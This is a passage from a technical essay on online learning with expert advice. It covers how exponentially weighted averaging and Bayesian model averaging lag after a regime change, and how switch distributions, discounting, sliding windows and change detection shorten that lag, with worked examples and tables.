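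This sets a lower bound on the excess loss from a regime change. Suppose B loses 9 units more than A in the first regime, noise included, and A loses 14 more than B in the second. Then B is the better single expert and loses 9 units more than "A then B". EWA also loses at least 9 units more than "A then B" at every constant step size.

### Following the leader

If the data were always as tidy as in the first example, there would be little reason not to use a very large η. The case against it is that a leader by a narrow margin is often about to lose. Consider these losses:

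| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

After round 1, expert 2 leads by half a unit, then loses 1 in round 2. Expert 1 now leads by half a unit and loses 1 in round 3, and the pattern repeats. Follow the Leader loses 1 in every round after the first, while each expert loses 1 only every other round. After 1,000 rounds, Follow the Leader's regret is about 500.

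Hartline proves that this failure extends to every deterministic rule that must pick one expert per round. An adversary who knows the rule can make the chosen expert fail and the others succeed in every round, so the regret is at least half a unit per round. Splitting the weight among the experts avoids the problem. In the sequence above, EWA's loss in every round after the first is 1/(1 + exp(−η/2)), which for small η is close to the 1/2 that each expert loses on average.

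Similar reversals can happen after a regime change, when the two cumulative losses are nearly equal and noise determines which expert leads. If one round moves the old best expert's lead from +0.5 to −0.5, its weight falls from 92% to 8% at η = 5, but only from 51% to 49% at η = 0.0745. If the loss difference has a standard deviation of σ per round, the noise outweighs the trend for roughly (σ/Δ)² rounds on either side of the point where the losses are equal. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 100 rounds in which a large step size can move nearly all the weight back and forth between the experts.

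Whether the jumping increases the loss depends on the noise. If the rounds are independent, the weights carry no information about the next round's noise, and the expected excess loss is still only Δ times the weight on the wrong expert. The jumping adds substantial loss when good and bad rounds tend to alternate, as in the sequence above. Under squared error, it also gives up the benefit of averaging.

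De Rooij and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, Follow the Leader's static regret is at most the number of times the leading expert changes. A clean regime change causes very few such changes. So Follow the Leader can look best by static regret on the same data where it lags for an entire regime.

### Four simulated data sets

De Rooij and colleagues tested how regret depends on the step size on four artificial data sets, each with 1,000 rounds and two experts. They set the first round's losses by hand. In every later round, one expert loses 1 and the other loses 0, with the losses assigned to keep expert 2's lead as close as possible to a target. The target is 0 in the first data set, 1.5 in the second, t^0.4 in the third and t^0.6 in the fourth.

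The first data set is the sequence on which Follow the Leader fails. The second looks almost the same, but expert 2's lead alternates between 1 and 2 and never disappears. In both, the lead takes only two values after the first round, so we can work out the regret at any constant step size by hand:

| Step size η | Regret, target 0 | Regret, target 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.0745 (minimizes the worst-case bound) | 9.6 | 10.2 |
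| 1 | 122.6 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 424.0 | 3.8 |
| Infinite | 499.8 | 0.5 |

These values agree with the published results. On the first data set, smaller step sizes do better. On the second, very small and very large step sizes both do well, and a step size near 1 does worst because the weights react strongly to each round without ever settling on expert 2. A difference of one unit in the cumulative losses is enough to make the worst step size the best.

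In the third data set, expert 2 slowly pulls ahead and finishes with a loss of 492 against 508. A large step size works better here. Follow the Leader and η = 1 both do very well, while the smaller η = 0.0745 has substantial regret because expert 2's weight rises only gradually, to about 77% by the end. In the fourth data set, the final losses are 468 and 532, and regret keeps falling as η increases.

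All four targets are constant or rising, so no data set contains a regime change after which expert 1 is better for long. The data sets show that no single step size suits every kind of noise, but they don't measure the lag. A forecaster who chose η = 5 because of the fourth data set would commit as strongly as possible to the old best expert.

### Constant and decreasing steps with random losses

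Mourtada and Gaïffas compare step sizes when the losses are random and one expert stays best by a gap of at least Δ. If η falls as 2·√(ln(N)/t), the expected regret against that expert is at most (4·ln(N) + 25)/Δ, however long the run. With a constant step size tuned to the number of rounds T, regret grows in proportion to √T even if the best expert always loses 0 and the others always lose 1. In this easy case, with 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the constant step size that minimizes the worst-case bound gives a regret of about 17. The decreasing step size gives about 1.8 because it is much larger in the early rounds.

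The limit is loose. With N = 10 and Δ = 0.1 it equals 342, and the ordinary worst-case bound of √(T·ln(N)) is lower until about round 50,000. The simulations are more informative. With ten experts whose average losses are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the decreasing step size performs nearly as well as Follow the Leader, while the constant step size and the doubling trick do clearly worse. In another simulation, two experts take turns losing for the first 79 rounds, and Follow the Leader's regret rises steeply. One of the two then wins every round. This simulation contains a change, but the experts' total losses are almost equal when it happens, so the winning expert has little ground to make up.

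On the one-switch example with n = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the decreasing step size gives an excess of 2.6 before the change and 6.7 after it. The total of 9.3 is slightly below the floor for constant step sizes because η is smaller while A's lead shrinks than it was while the lead grew, so A has less weight at any given lead after the change. For long regimes, this saving grows only like √n, while the total grows like n.

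*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable view of the loss caused by the lag. It assumes random losses with a fixed gap Δ and an adversary who can alter what the forecaster observes by at most C in total. In its main example with two experts, the best expert appears to lose 1 and the other 0 in each of the first C rounds, after which the forecaster sees the true losses. For the forecaster, this is a regime change with a gap of 1 before and Δ after.

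"Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice" proves that EWA with a decreasing step size applied to the whole cumulative loss has an expected regret of order ln(N)/Δ + C, and that no algorithm can improve on this order. The lag formula explains the C term. The weights reach parity C/Δ rounds after the change, and each of these rounds adds about Δ to the regret, for a total of about C. If each loss instead keeps the step size of its own round, the lag is about C/Δ² rounds and the added regret about C/Δ, which is also the order the paper proves for that version. With C = 50 and Δ = 0.1, the first version lags by about 500 rounds and adds about 50 to the regret, while the second lags by about 6,000 rounds and adds about 600. In the paper's simulations, the second version did better without corruption and much worse with it.

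So if the early rounds were misleading, EWA recovers from them with about as little added regret as any method could. But Amir and colleagues measure regret against an expert that was truly best all along. In a real regime change, A's early success was genuine, and the relevant comparison is with following A and then switching to B.

### Automatic tuning

AdaHedge chooses η from the data, so the forecaster need not know the number of rounds or the size of the losses in advance. Its benchmark is the mix loss. In each round it computes the mixability gap, the amount by which the weighted-average loss exceeds the mix loss. It then sets

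η(t) = ln(N) / (sum of all mixability gaps before round t).

The sum starts at zero, so the first step size is infinite. The gap is close to zero when the experts' losses are similar or when one expert has nearly all the weight, and it is large when the weights are spread over experts with very different losses. AdaHedge therefore keeps η high while the data look easy and lowers it when they look hard. Its regret over T rounds is at most

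2·√(ln(N)·L*·(T − L*)/T) + (16/3)·ln(N) + 2,

where L* is the best expert's cumulative loss and losses lie between 0 and 1. The weights also stay the same if we multiply all the losses by a constant, so a temperature service that uses squared error gets identical weights in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Mixability gaps are never negative, so their sum never falls and η never rises, as Ballarin and colleagues also note. De Rooij and colleagues describe a "nasty feedback loop" that can follow, in which a few difficult early rounds lower η and spread the weights more evenly. The more even weights make later mixability gaps larger, which lowers η again. On their second data set, AdaHedge's regret was close to its worst-case bound, while Follow the Leader's was 1/2. FlipFlop limits this damage by using an infinite step size for some periods. Its regret is at most 5.64 times Follow the Leader's, plus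 4.64, and it keeps a worst-case guarantee similar to AdaHedge's.

Neither algorithm is designed to shorten the lag. On the one-switch example, if the better expert loses 0 per round and the other loses 0.1, AdaHedge's step size drops to about 11 within ten rounds and stays there, because A has almost all the weight and the mixability gaps vanish. The gaps remain tiny for most of the second regime, until shortly before parity, because the mix loss uses the same lopsided weights and so is also about 0.1 per round. AdaHedge's excess is 0.08 before the change and just under 10 after it, much the same as for a constant η of 10.

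De Rooij and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could always come within a constant factor of the best fixed step size in hindsight. Such an algorithm would not help here, because even the best fixed step size loses Δ·n.

Algorithms without a step size also need extra mechanisms. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) describes AdaNormalHedge, which has no parameters to tune. To follow a changing best expert, it adds a new copy of every expert in each round, and each copy counts only the losses from its starting round onwards. With 10 experts, that makes 10,000 copies after 1,000 rounds. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) adapts Squint, whose original weights depend on all the data since round 1. A forecaster that knew when the environment would change could restart Squint or Hedge at each change. Because the forecaster does not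 know this, the modified version has to keep the regret small on every possible interval.

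## The same lag in Bayesian model averaging

In Bayesian model averaging, a statistician gives each of several models a prior probability, updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule as data arrive, and uses them as weights to average the models' forecasts. This is EWA with logarithmic loss and a step size of 1, so the weights have the same lag. The Bayesian version also makes explicit the assumption behind the lag, that one model is right from the first round to the last.

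### From the update rule to Bayes's rule

Suppose each expert gives a probability to every possible outcome, and let p(i,t) be the probability that expert i gave to the outcome that occurred in round t. Its logarithmic loss is ℓ(i,t) = −ln p(i,t). This is zero if the expert was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p(i,t) approaches zero. With η = 1, EWA multiplies each weight by exp(−ℓ(i,t)), which is simply p(i,t). After normalization,

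w(i,t+1) = w(i,t)·p(i,t) / (w(1,t)·p(1,t) + … + w(N,t)·p(N,t)).

This update is Bayes's rule. The starting weights are the prior, the old weight is the model's probability before the outcome, p(i,t) is the likelihood, and the denominator is the total probability of the outcome. Over many rounds the likelihoods multiply, so exp(−L(i,t)) is the probability that model i gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

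In the rain example, expert A assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 to the four outcomes that occurred, and their product is 0.173. The products for B and C are 0.063 and 0.043. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives posterior probabilities of 0.62, 0.22 and 0.16.

EWA with squared error can also produce Bayesian posterior probabilities. If each expert's forecast is the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ², the expert's logarithmic loss is (y − x)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and the EWA weights are posterior probabilities when η = 1/(2σ²). For temperature forecasts with a typical error of 2 degrees (σ = 2), η is 1/8.

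Under logarithmic loss at η = 1, the combination's loss equals the mix loss. Its cumulative loss therefore exceeds that of the best model by at most ln(1/w), where w is that model's prior probability, however many rounds there are. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) point out in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that the combination's cumulative loss is also never lower than that of the best single model.

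The posterior probability of model A is the probability that A generated every outcome so far, assuming that one of the models did. Under this assumption, a switch from A to B after round 200 has a prior probability of zero, so no data can make its posterior probability positive. If such a switch does occur, and each model has the same average log-likelihood advantage per round in its own period, A still has nearly all the weight at round 300 because it explains the 300 outcomes as a whole better than B does. The lag therefore follows from correct updating under the assumption that a single model generated every outcome.

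### The catch-up phenomenon

The best model can change even when the source of the data doesn't. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) show this in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* with Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Two Markov models predict the text one character at a time. The first-order model bases its probabilities on the preceding character, and the second-order model on the preceding two. Each starts with a uniform prior over its parameters and updates it after each character. Losses are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

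The first-order model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and gains a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second-order model predicts better from then on, but its cumulative loss doesn't fall below the first-order model's until about character 310,000. Bayesian averaging behaves like the first-order model until then, so over those 210,000 or so characters it loses about 40,000 bits more than the second-order model. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon.

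The numbers fit the lag formula. The first-order model gains 0.4 bits per character on average before the change, and the second-order model gains about 0.19 afterwards. At that average rate, the second-order model's weight would rise from 1% to 99% in only about 70 characters, after a wait of 210,000 characters.

The second-order model needs 100,000 characters to learn its parameters because it has far more of them; the text itself does not change at that point. In a later version of the work, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) use *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which contains 84 distinct symbols. The first-order model then has 84 × 83 = 6,972 parameters and the second-order model has 585,648. Under the uniform prior, each symbol has a probability of 1/84 in a new context. Even after a context has occurred ten times, always followed by the same letter, the model gives that letter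 a probability of only 11/94, or 12%. On this book the first-order model leads by about 7,200 bits after 26,000 characters, and the second-order model catches up at about 58,000.

The models are deliberately crude, but the effect also occurs when the larger model is exactly right and has one extra parameter. Suppose the data are normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean μ. Model 1 fixes the mean at zero, and model 2 estimates it. After n observations, the squared error of model 2's estimate averages 1/n, while model 1's squared error is always μ². Model 2 therefore predicts better once n exceeds n0 = 1/μ², but its expected cumulative loss falls below model 1's only when ln(n)/n drops below 1/n0. For μ = 0.1, model 2 predicts better after 100 observations but has the lower expected cumulative loss only after about 650.

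This lag is long but cheap, since model 1's lead, and so the cost, is less than 3 bits.

### A prior over sequences of models

Van Erven and colleagues keep Bayes's rule and change the prior. Their switch distribution spreads prior probability over sequences of models, such as "first-order up to character 100,000, then second-order". Each sequence forecasts with whichever model it specifies at that point, and the switch distribution is the Bayesian average of all these forecasts. Ordinary model averaging is the special case in which every sequence that switches has a prior probability of zero.

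Van Erven and colleagues give a prior that meets the conditions of all their theorems. The number of blocks in a sequence is m with probability 2^(−m), so half the prior probability goes to sequences that never switch. The first switch comes at round t with probability 1/(t·(t − 1)), and later switches follow the same distribution, restricted to rounds after the previous switch. Each block's model is drawn uniformly.

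This prior limits how much more the switch distribution can lose on *Dorian Gray* than the ideal sequence of models. That sequence has two blocks (probability 1/4), one particular model in each (1/2 × 1/2), and a switch near character 100,000 (about 1 in 10 billion), so its prior probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹², or 2⁻³⁷. A Bayesian average gives the data at least the probability that any one sequence gives it, multiplied by that sequence's prior probability. The switch distribution's cumulative loss therefore exceeds the ideal sequence's by at most about 37 bits, while ordinary averaging's exceeds it by about 40,000. On data where switching is useless, the switch distribution loses at most 1 bit more than ordinary averaging, because half its prior is on sequences that never switch.

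There are too many sequences to track individually, but the algorithm needs only two weights per model. One is the total probability of the sequences that are using the model now and will switch again, and the other is the total probability of those that have settled on it for good. After each outcome, the algorithm multiplies both weights by the probability that the model gave to that outcome. In round n it then takes about 1/n of the total unsettled weight and divides it among the models. Fixed Share, an older algorithm, corresponds to a prior in which the chance of a switch is the same in every round. The running time is proportional to the number of models times the number of outcomes.

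### Consistency and convergence rates

Van Erven and colleagues designed the switch distribution to address an old dilemma in statistical model selection. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) tends to choose models that predict well, but it can keep choosing too large a model no matter how much data arrives. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is consistent, meaning it eventually settles on the true model if that model is among the candidates, but its forecasts typically improve more slowly, by a factor of order log n. Van Erven and colleagues attribute this to the catch-up phenomenon.

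They prove that the switch distribution is consistent, meaning that if one of the models is true, its posterior probability tends to 1, except possibly for a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. The result requires that each model predicts by Bayesian averaging over its own parameters, and that unlimited further data would distinguish any two models with certainty, whatever the data so far. The prior over sequences must also give every never-switching sequence a positive probability and not put too much weight on further switches. The proof depends on the sequences that switch only finitely often.

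The forecasting results concern cumulative risk, the expected total logarithmic loss in excess of what the true distribution would incur. One example is estimating a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1 with histograms. More data justify more bins, and about n^(1/3) bins is a good number for n observations. The best achievable worst-case cumulative risk also grows like n^(1/3), and the switch distribution attains this rate. Earlier work suggests that the risk of ordinary averaging is larger by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), though van Erven and colleagues have no formal proof of this. They attribute the difference to the catch-up phenomenon, which recurs every time a larger number of bins becomes best.

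The 2011 version has a more general theorem for independent and identically distributed data. It shows that the switch distribution's cumulative risk matches that of the best model selection rule, up to a factor that tends to 1, if the number of models grows no faster than a power of n and the best achievable cumulative risk grows somewhat faster than (log n)². The theorem requires adding modified copies of the models, which multiplies the running time by n. A faster version has stronger conditions and a worse constant. An earlier conference paper, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij's *Catching Up Faster in Bayesian Model Selection and Model Averaging*, also contained a convergence theorem, but Koolen later found a serious error in its proof and interpretation.

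None of this fully removes the dilemma. Yang showed in 2005 that, when the true model is on the list, no method can be both consistent and optimal in its risk at each sample size. In *Almost the best of three worlds*, van der Pas and Grünwald (2016) prove that, for two nested models from the exponential family, which includes the normal distributions, switching is consistent and comes within a factor of log log n of the optimal rate. That factor grows slowly, and ln ln n is only 2.6 at a million observations. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) calls the dilemma "almost" solved.

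### Objections from other statisticians

The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published the final version, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij's *Catching up faster by switching sooner* (2012), which drew comments from other statisticians. Murray, in *Discussion on the paper*, blames the second-order model's prior. Under a uniform prior, the model can't use what it learns about one pair of characters for any other pair. So it does worse than the first-order model on small samples, even when a second-order Markov model generated the text. Murray ran *Alice* through a standard "smoothed" version, which fills in rare contexts with statistics from shorter ones. After the first few characters it beat both Markov models throughout, and the catch-up phenomenon disappeared. It also beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits over the first half of the book, about seven times the 7,200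 bits at stake in the switching.

Van Erven and colleagues answered a cruder form of this objection in 2008. Some Bayesians had told them that the phenomenon was a case of "garbage in, garbage out" and that the remedy was a better model and prior. Van Erven's group agreed that a better model is preferable when someone can find one. But they argued that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that a practitioner in a hurry needs to make the best use of imperfect models.

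For *Alice*, Murray has the stronger case, because language modellers already knew how to build the better model. A service that combines forecasts from five weather centres, however, has to treat their models as black boxes and can't repair the priors inside them. Murray accepts that the phenomenon may be hard to avoid in fields with less modelling experience.

Christian Robert and Nicolas Chopin question whether the method is Bayesian at all. In a comment that Robert posted as Xi'an in *Catching up faster by switching sooner*, they object that every model learns from the whole past, including the stretches in which a sequence uses a different model, which they consider a form of using the data twice. They would prefer a change-point model, in which each model learns only from its own stretch of data. They also find the "frozen strategies", the modified copies in the strongest theorem, hard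 to defend, and expect the method to require too much computation for complicated time-series models.

The objection about learning from the whole past depends on why the ranking changed. If the source of the data has changed, earlier data may mislead a model, and a change-point model would rightly ignore them. In *Dorian Gray* the source is the same throughout, so a second-order model that began learning at character 100,000 would lack the earlier data that make it the better forecaster. The charge of double use is also weaker in one respect, because each model makes its forecast before the outcome used to score it is known. Koolen and de Rooij describe such methods as technically Bayesian, but they don't interpret the prior as a belief.

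Robert and Chopin also suggest a prior under which the method keeps switching indefinitely, always to a more complex model. This suits data that no model on the list can describe exactly. If one of the models is true, however, the method would eventually switch away from it and so would no longer be consistent.

### When a prior over sequences is the more honest assumption

A prior over single models implies near certainty that no other forecaster will do much better. By a standard inequality, if data come from a given distribution, the probability that another forecaster beats it by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). Van Erven and colleagues apply this to *Dorian Gray*. Someone who truly held the prior of ordinary model averaging would, before seeing any text, give the switch distribution's 40,000-bit advantage a probability of at most 2^(−40,000). Few forecasters are that confident that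 the ranking of their models will never change.

The single-model prior is reasonable when the models are fixed, the source is stable and one of the models is close to the truth. It is hard to defend if the experts are still learning, their owners revise them, or the source may change. A prior over sequences covers all of these cases without specifying which will occur. Under logarithmic loss, allowing switches that turn out to be unnecessary may add 1 bit of loss, which is a small penalty.

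In van Erven and colleagues' prior, the chance of a further switch falls roughly as 1/n, which suits models that learn and then settle. For a daily forecasting service whose best expert keeps changing, after ten years this prior would put the chance of a switch on any given day at about 1 in 3,650, even among sequences that have yet to settle. A constant chance of switching describes such a service better, as does the assumption in dynamic model averaging that old evidence loses its value at a steady rate.

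## Forgetting old losses, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy

If old evidence loses its value at a steady rate, a forecaster can build this into EWA by shrinking every past loss a little in each round. Let γ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1. Expert i's discounted loss after round t is

D(i,t) = ℓ(i,t) + γ·ℓ(i,t−1) + γ²·ℓ(i,t−2) + …,

and its weight in the next round is proportional to exp(−η·D(i,t)). Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary EWA. At γ = 0.99, a loss counts for 37% of its original size after 100 rounds and for almost nothing after 1,000. The computation stays cheap, because each new D is the latest loss plus γ times the old D.

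### The lag with a discount

Suppose again that expert A is better by Δ1 per round for a long time, and that B is then better by Δ2 per round. A's lead no longer grows without limit. It levels off at Δ1/(1−γ), where the amount that fades in each round equals the amount that A gains. After k rounds of the new regime, the lead is

γ^k·Δ1/(1−γ) − Δ2·(1−γ^k)/(1−γ).

This is zero when γ^k = Δ2/(Δ1 + Δ2), so

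lag = ln(1 + Δ1/Δ2)/ln(1/γ) rounds.

The length of the first regime has dropped out. With equal gaps, the lag is ln(2)/ln(1/γ), which is the half-life of the discount, the time in which an old loss fades to half its size. At γ = 0.99 that is 69 rounds. The daily service with one clear favourite for ten years would therefore change its ranking after 69 days instead of another ten years. (If the first regime is short, the lag is a little shorter. After 200 rounds it is 62, because A's lead has not quite levelled off.)

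The sizes of the gaps also matter less, because they affect the lag only through the logarithm of their ratio. At γ = 0.99, if A's old margin is four times B's new one, the lag is 160 rounds instead of four times the length of the first regime. The expert that once missed by 10 degrees catches up after about 109 rounds instead of 200. On *Dorian Gray*, the average gaps before and after the change give a lag of about 1,100 characters at γ = 0.999, where Bayesian averaging took 210,000.

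As before, the step size η affects only how strongly the weights favor one expert, but the log-odds now have a ceiling of η·Δ/(1−γ). With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the better expert's weight settles at about 99% if η is 0.5, and at 62% if η is 0.05. At γ = 0.95 and η = 0.5 it settles at only 73%, so a forecaster who lowers γ has to raise η to keep the weights equally concentrated. The ceiling also prevents most cases of a weight rounding to zero. With losses between 0 and 1, η = 5 and γ = 0.99, the log-odds can't exceed 500, and in double precision a weight rounds to zero only at about 745.

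### Sliding windows

A sliding window is a cruder way to forget. The forecaster adds up each expert's losses over the last W rounds and ignores everything older. After k rounds of the new regime, the window holds W − k old rounds and k new ones, so A's lead is (W − k)·Δ1 − k·Δ2. It reaches zero after

W·Δ1/(Δ1 + Δ2) rounds,

which is half the window when the gaps are equal. The lag can never exceed W, however large A's old margin was.

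With a window of W rounds, a very bad forecast counts in full for W rounds and then drops out all at once, so the weights can jump in a round when nothing unusual happened. Discounting makes the effect of the same mistake fade gradually.

Yoshida, Hatano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Online Prediction Using Weighted Windows*, describe the difficulty of choosing W. A long window reacts slowly to a change, and a short one follows temporary noise. (Their answer is to run many window lengths at once and combine them. Pfitzner and colleagues tried a window on Météo-France's temperature forecasts.)

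### What faster switching costs

Suppose there has been no change for a long time and A is better than B by Δ per round on average. The loss difference also contains noise with standard deviation σ, independent from round to round. A's discounted lead then has an average of Δ/(1−γ) and a variance of σ²·(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the probability that B is ahead by chance:

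Φ(−(Δ/σ)·√((1+γ)/(1−γ))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The formula is exact for normal noise and a good approximation otherwise when γ is close to 1.

This table is for a gap that is a tenth of the noise (Δ/σ = 0.1) and equally large before and after a change. The last column gives the average time between rounds in which the worse expert takes the lead although nothing has changed.

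| γ | Lag after a change | Rounds with the wrong expert ahead | Rounds between false changes of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 27% | about 24 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 16% | about 51 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 8% | about 120 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 2% | about 460 |
| 0.999 | 693 | about 4 in a million | about 3 million |

Under ordinary EWA, the ranking of experts becomes more reliable as a regime goes on, but with a discount the error rate never falls below the level in the table, even if the same expert stays best forever.

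For a fixed error rate, the lag grows with the square of σ/Δ. At an error rate of 5%, the lag is about 94 rounds when the gap is a tenth of the noise and about 375 when it is a twentieth. Positive correlation between successive rounds raises the error rate. If the noise in consecutive loss differences has a correlation of 0.5, as it might when one weather pattern persists for days, the error rate at γ = 0.99 rises from 8% to 21%.

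A window of W rounds has an error rate of Φ(−(Δ/σ)·√W), which equals the discount's error rate when W = (1+γ)/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, that is 199 rounds, and the window's lag is about 100 rounds, compared with 69 for the discount. The discount is faster unless A's old margin was more than about four times B's new one. Above that ratio, the window is faster because its lag has an upper limit.

The best discount depends on how long regimes last. Suppose A and B alternate as the better expert in regimes of equal length, again with Δ/σ = 0.1, and the forecaster always follows the expert with the lower discounted loss, which is the limit of very large η. The table gives the expected number of rounds per regime in which the forecaster follows the worse expert. Multiplying this number by Δ gives the expected excess loss per regime.

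| γ | Regimes of 200 rounds | Regimes of 1,000 rounds | Regimes of 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 62 | 275 | 2,670 |
| 0.99 | 76 | 155 | 870 |
| 0.999 | 99 | 405 | 720 |
| 1 (no discount) | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

A different discount is best in each column. In regimes of 200 rounds, even the best of these discounts is wrong almost a third of the time, because 200 rounds are too few to detect a gap this small reliably.

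A discount also weakens the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the forecaster uses exp(−η·γ·D) for the weights, which changes neither the ranking nor the lag. The regret proof for EWA then needs one extra step, an application of Jensen's inequality in each round, and the discounted regret against any expert is at most

ln(N)/η + η/(8·(1−γ)).

This is the static bound with the number of rounds T replaced by 1/(1−γ). With 10 experts and γ = 0.99, the best η is 0.43 and the bound is 10.7. The discounts add up to 100, so the bound is about 0.107 per round, compared with 0.034 for ordinary EWA over 1,000 rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, point out that a bound on discounted regret is informative in the long run only if the sum of the discounts grows without limit. With a constant γ the sum stays bounded, so the bound per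 round never shrinks to zero.

*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) analyses the same trade-off for a forecaster that fits a regression as the data arrive. In the paper's opening example, the standard method lags after a change, as ordinary EWA does.

Jacobsen and Cutkosky discount old losses by a factor γ, and their bound on the extra loss is roughly M·P + V/M. Here M = γ/(1−γ) measures the length of the memory, P measures how much the best regression changes over the run, and V grows with the number of rounds. The bound is smallest when M = √(V/P), so if changes of a given size come a quarter as often, the memory should be about twice as long. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the resulting bound. The best γ depends on changes that aren't known in advance, so their algorithm learns it during the run.

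### How much evidence a change takes

Discounting old losses is only one way to detect a change, and a better rule might detect it sooner. Statisticians have worked out how much sooner in the study of quickest change detection, where an observer watches a stream of data and raises an alarm when its distribution seems to have changed. An alarm raised before any change is a false alarm.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, derived the basic limit, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out in modern form. If false alarms come no more often than once every F rounds on average, the worst-case average delay in detecting a real change is at least about

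ln(F)/D rounds

when F is large. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of a change that one round provides once the change has happened. The observer needs evidence of about ln(F) to keep false alarms that rare, and it arrives at a rate of D per round.

In the example, the loss difference is normal with standard deviation σ, and its average shifts from Δ in A's favour to Δ in B's favour. The divergence is then D = 2·(Δ/σ)², or 0.02 when Δ/σ = 0.1. If we allow one false alarm in 10,000 rounds, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.02, or about 460 rounds.

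Lorden's formula is accurate when false alarms are very rare, but at this rate it overstates the delay. We can get a better estimate from CuSum (cumulative sum), a rule that has exactly the smallest possible worst-case delay. In each round, CuSum adds the log-likelihood ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. By a standard approximation, its delay is (x − 1 + exp(−x))/D, where x solves exp(x) − x − 1 = F·D. For F = 10,000, x is 5.33 and the delay is about 217 rounds.

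So nobody can reliably detect this change within a few dozen rounds, even knowing the size of the gap and the distribution of the noise. The lag of 13.5 rounds at γ = 0.95 is consistent with this, because the ranking then also changes falsely about every 24 rounds. A fairer comparison uses γ = 0.99, where false changes occur about every 120 rounds and the lag is 69 rounds. CuSum with the same false alarm rate has a delay of about 41 rounds. Lag and worst-case delay are slightly different measures, but the discount appears to be within a factor of two of the limit.

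CuSum's advantage over ordinary EWA comes from the reset. While A is better, the total keeps returning to zero, so B has no accumulated deficit to overcome later.

CuSum requires both distributions to be known. When the distribution after the change is unknown but belongs to a known family, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions with the same leading term, but these must store past data. They also show that small changes can take many observations to detect. In a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, an algorithm that is optimal for a random change point takes about 500 observations to detect the rise.

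### Dynamic model averaging

Bayesian statisticians arrived at the same discount. In *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) predicted the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill, using several models, any of which might be best at a given moment. A full treatment would specify the probability of staying with each model or switching to each of the others, which takes 289 numbers for 17 models. Instead, before each prediction they raise every model's probability to a power slightly below 1 and normalize. At a power of 0.99, odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 95 to 1. Bayes's rule then updates the flattened probabilities.

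Raftery and colleagues show that the log-odds between two models become a sum of past log-likelihood ratios, each multiplied by the power once for every round of its age. The power is therefore the discount factor γ, and dynamic model averaging is discounted EWA with logarithmic loss and η = 1. The lag formula applies to it unchanged. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) gives the two extremes: γ = 1 is ordinary Bayesian model averaging, and γ = 0 gives every model equal weight in every round. (At γ = 0, the weights defined at the start of this section would depend on the latest loss alone. The difference arises because the flattening comes after the latest outcome, so even that outcome counts only γ times.)

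Raftery and colleagues also add a small constant, 0.001 divided by the number of models, to each flattened probability, so that no model's probability can round to zero.

The mill records a sample every 4 centimetres, so a discount of 0.99 has a half-life of just under 3 metres of strip. The thickness readings arrive 24 samples late, which adds to any lag. The results changed little for discounts between 0.97 and 0.995, although the half-life ranges from 23 to 138 samples. One likely reason is that one of the engineers' three existing models was clearly the best, so there was little switching to do.

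The gains from using all 17 models came mostly at the start, before the process settled. Over the first 175 predictions, the mean squared error was 68.9 with all 17, against 77.5 for the best of the original three. Over the remaining 18,858 samples, the errors were 20.6 and 20.7.

Raftery and colleagues tested switching directly in a simulation that kept the mill's inputs but generated the output from one model for the first 12,000 samples and from a larger one afterwards. The log-odds favoured the correct model 81% of the time before the change and 79% after it. By the accuracy formula, an error rate of about 20% at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 0.06 standard deviations. The errors were mild, since the odds in favour of the wrong model exceeded 3 to 1 less than 1% of the time.

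*Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) repeats its forecasting experiments with several discount factors for dynamic model averaging. Very low discount factors did well on two highly unstable data sets, but no better than a competing method with stronger guarantees. On three other data sets, dynamic model averaging did worse than the paper's own methods at every discount factor tested. The paper also notes that dynamic model averaging resembles a sliding window and loses many of the statistical properties of ordinary Bayesian averaging. For example, it is not consistent, because the discounted weights never settle on the true model.

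### How much the old data are worth

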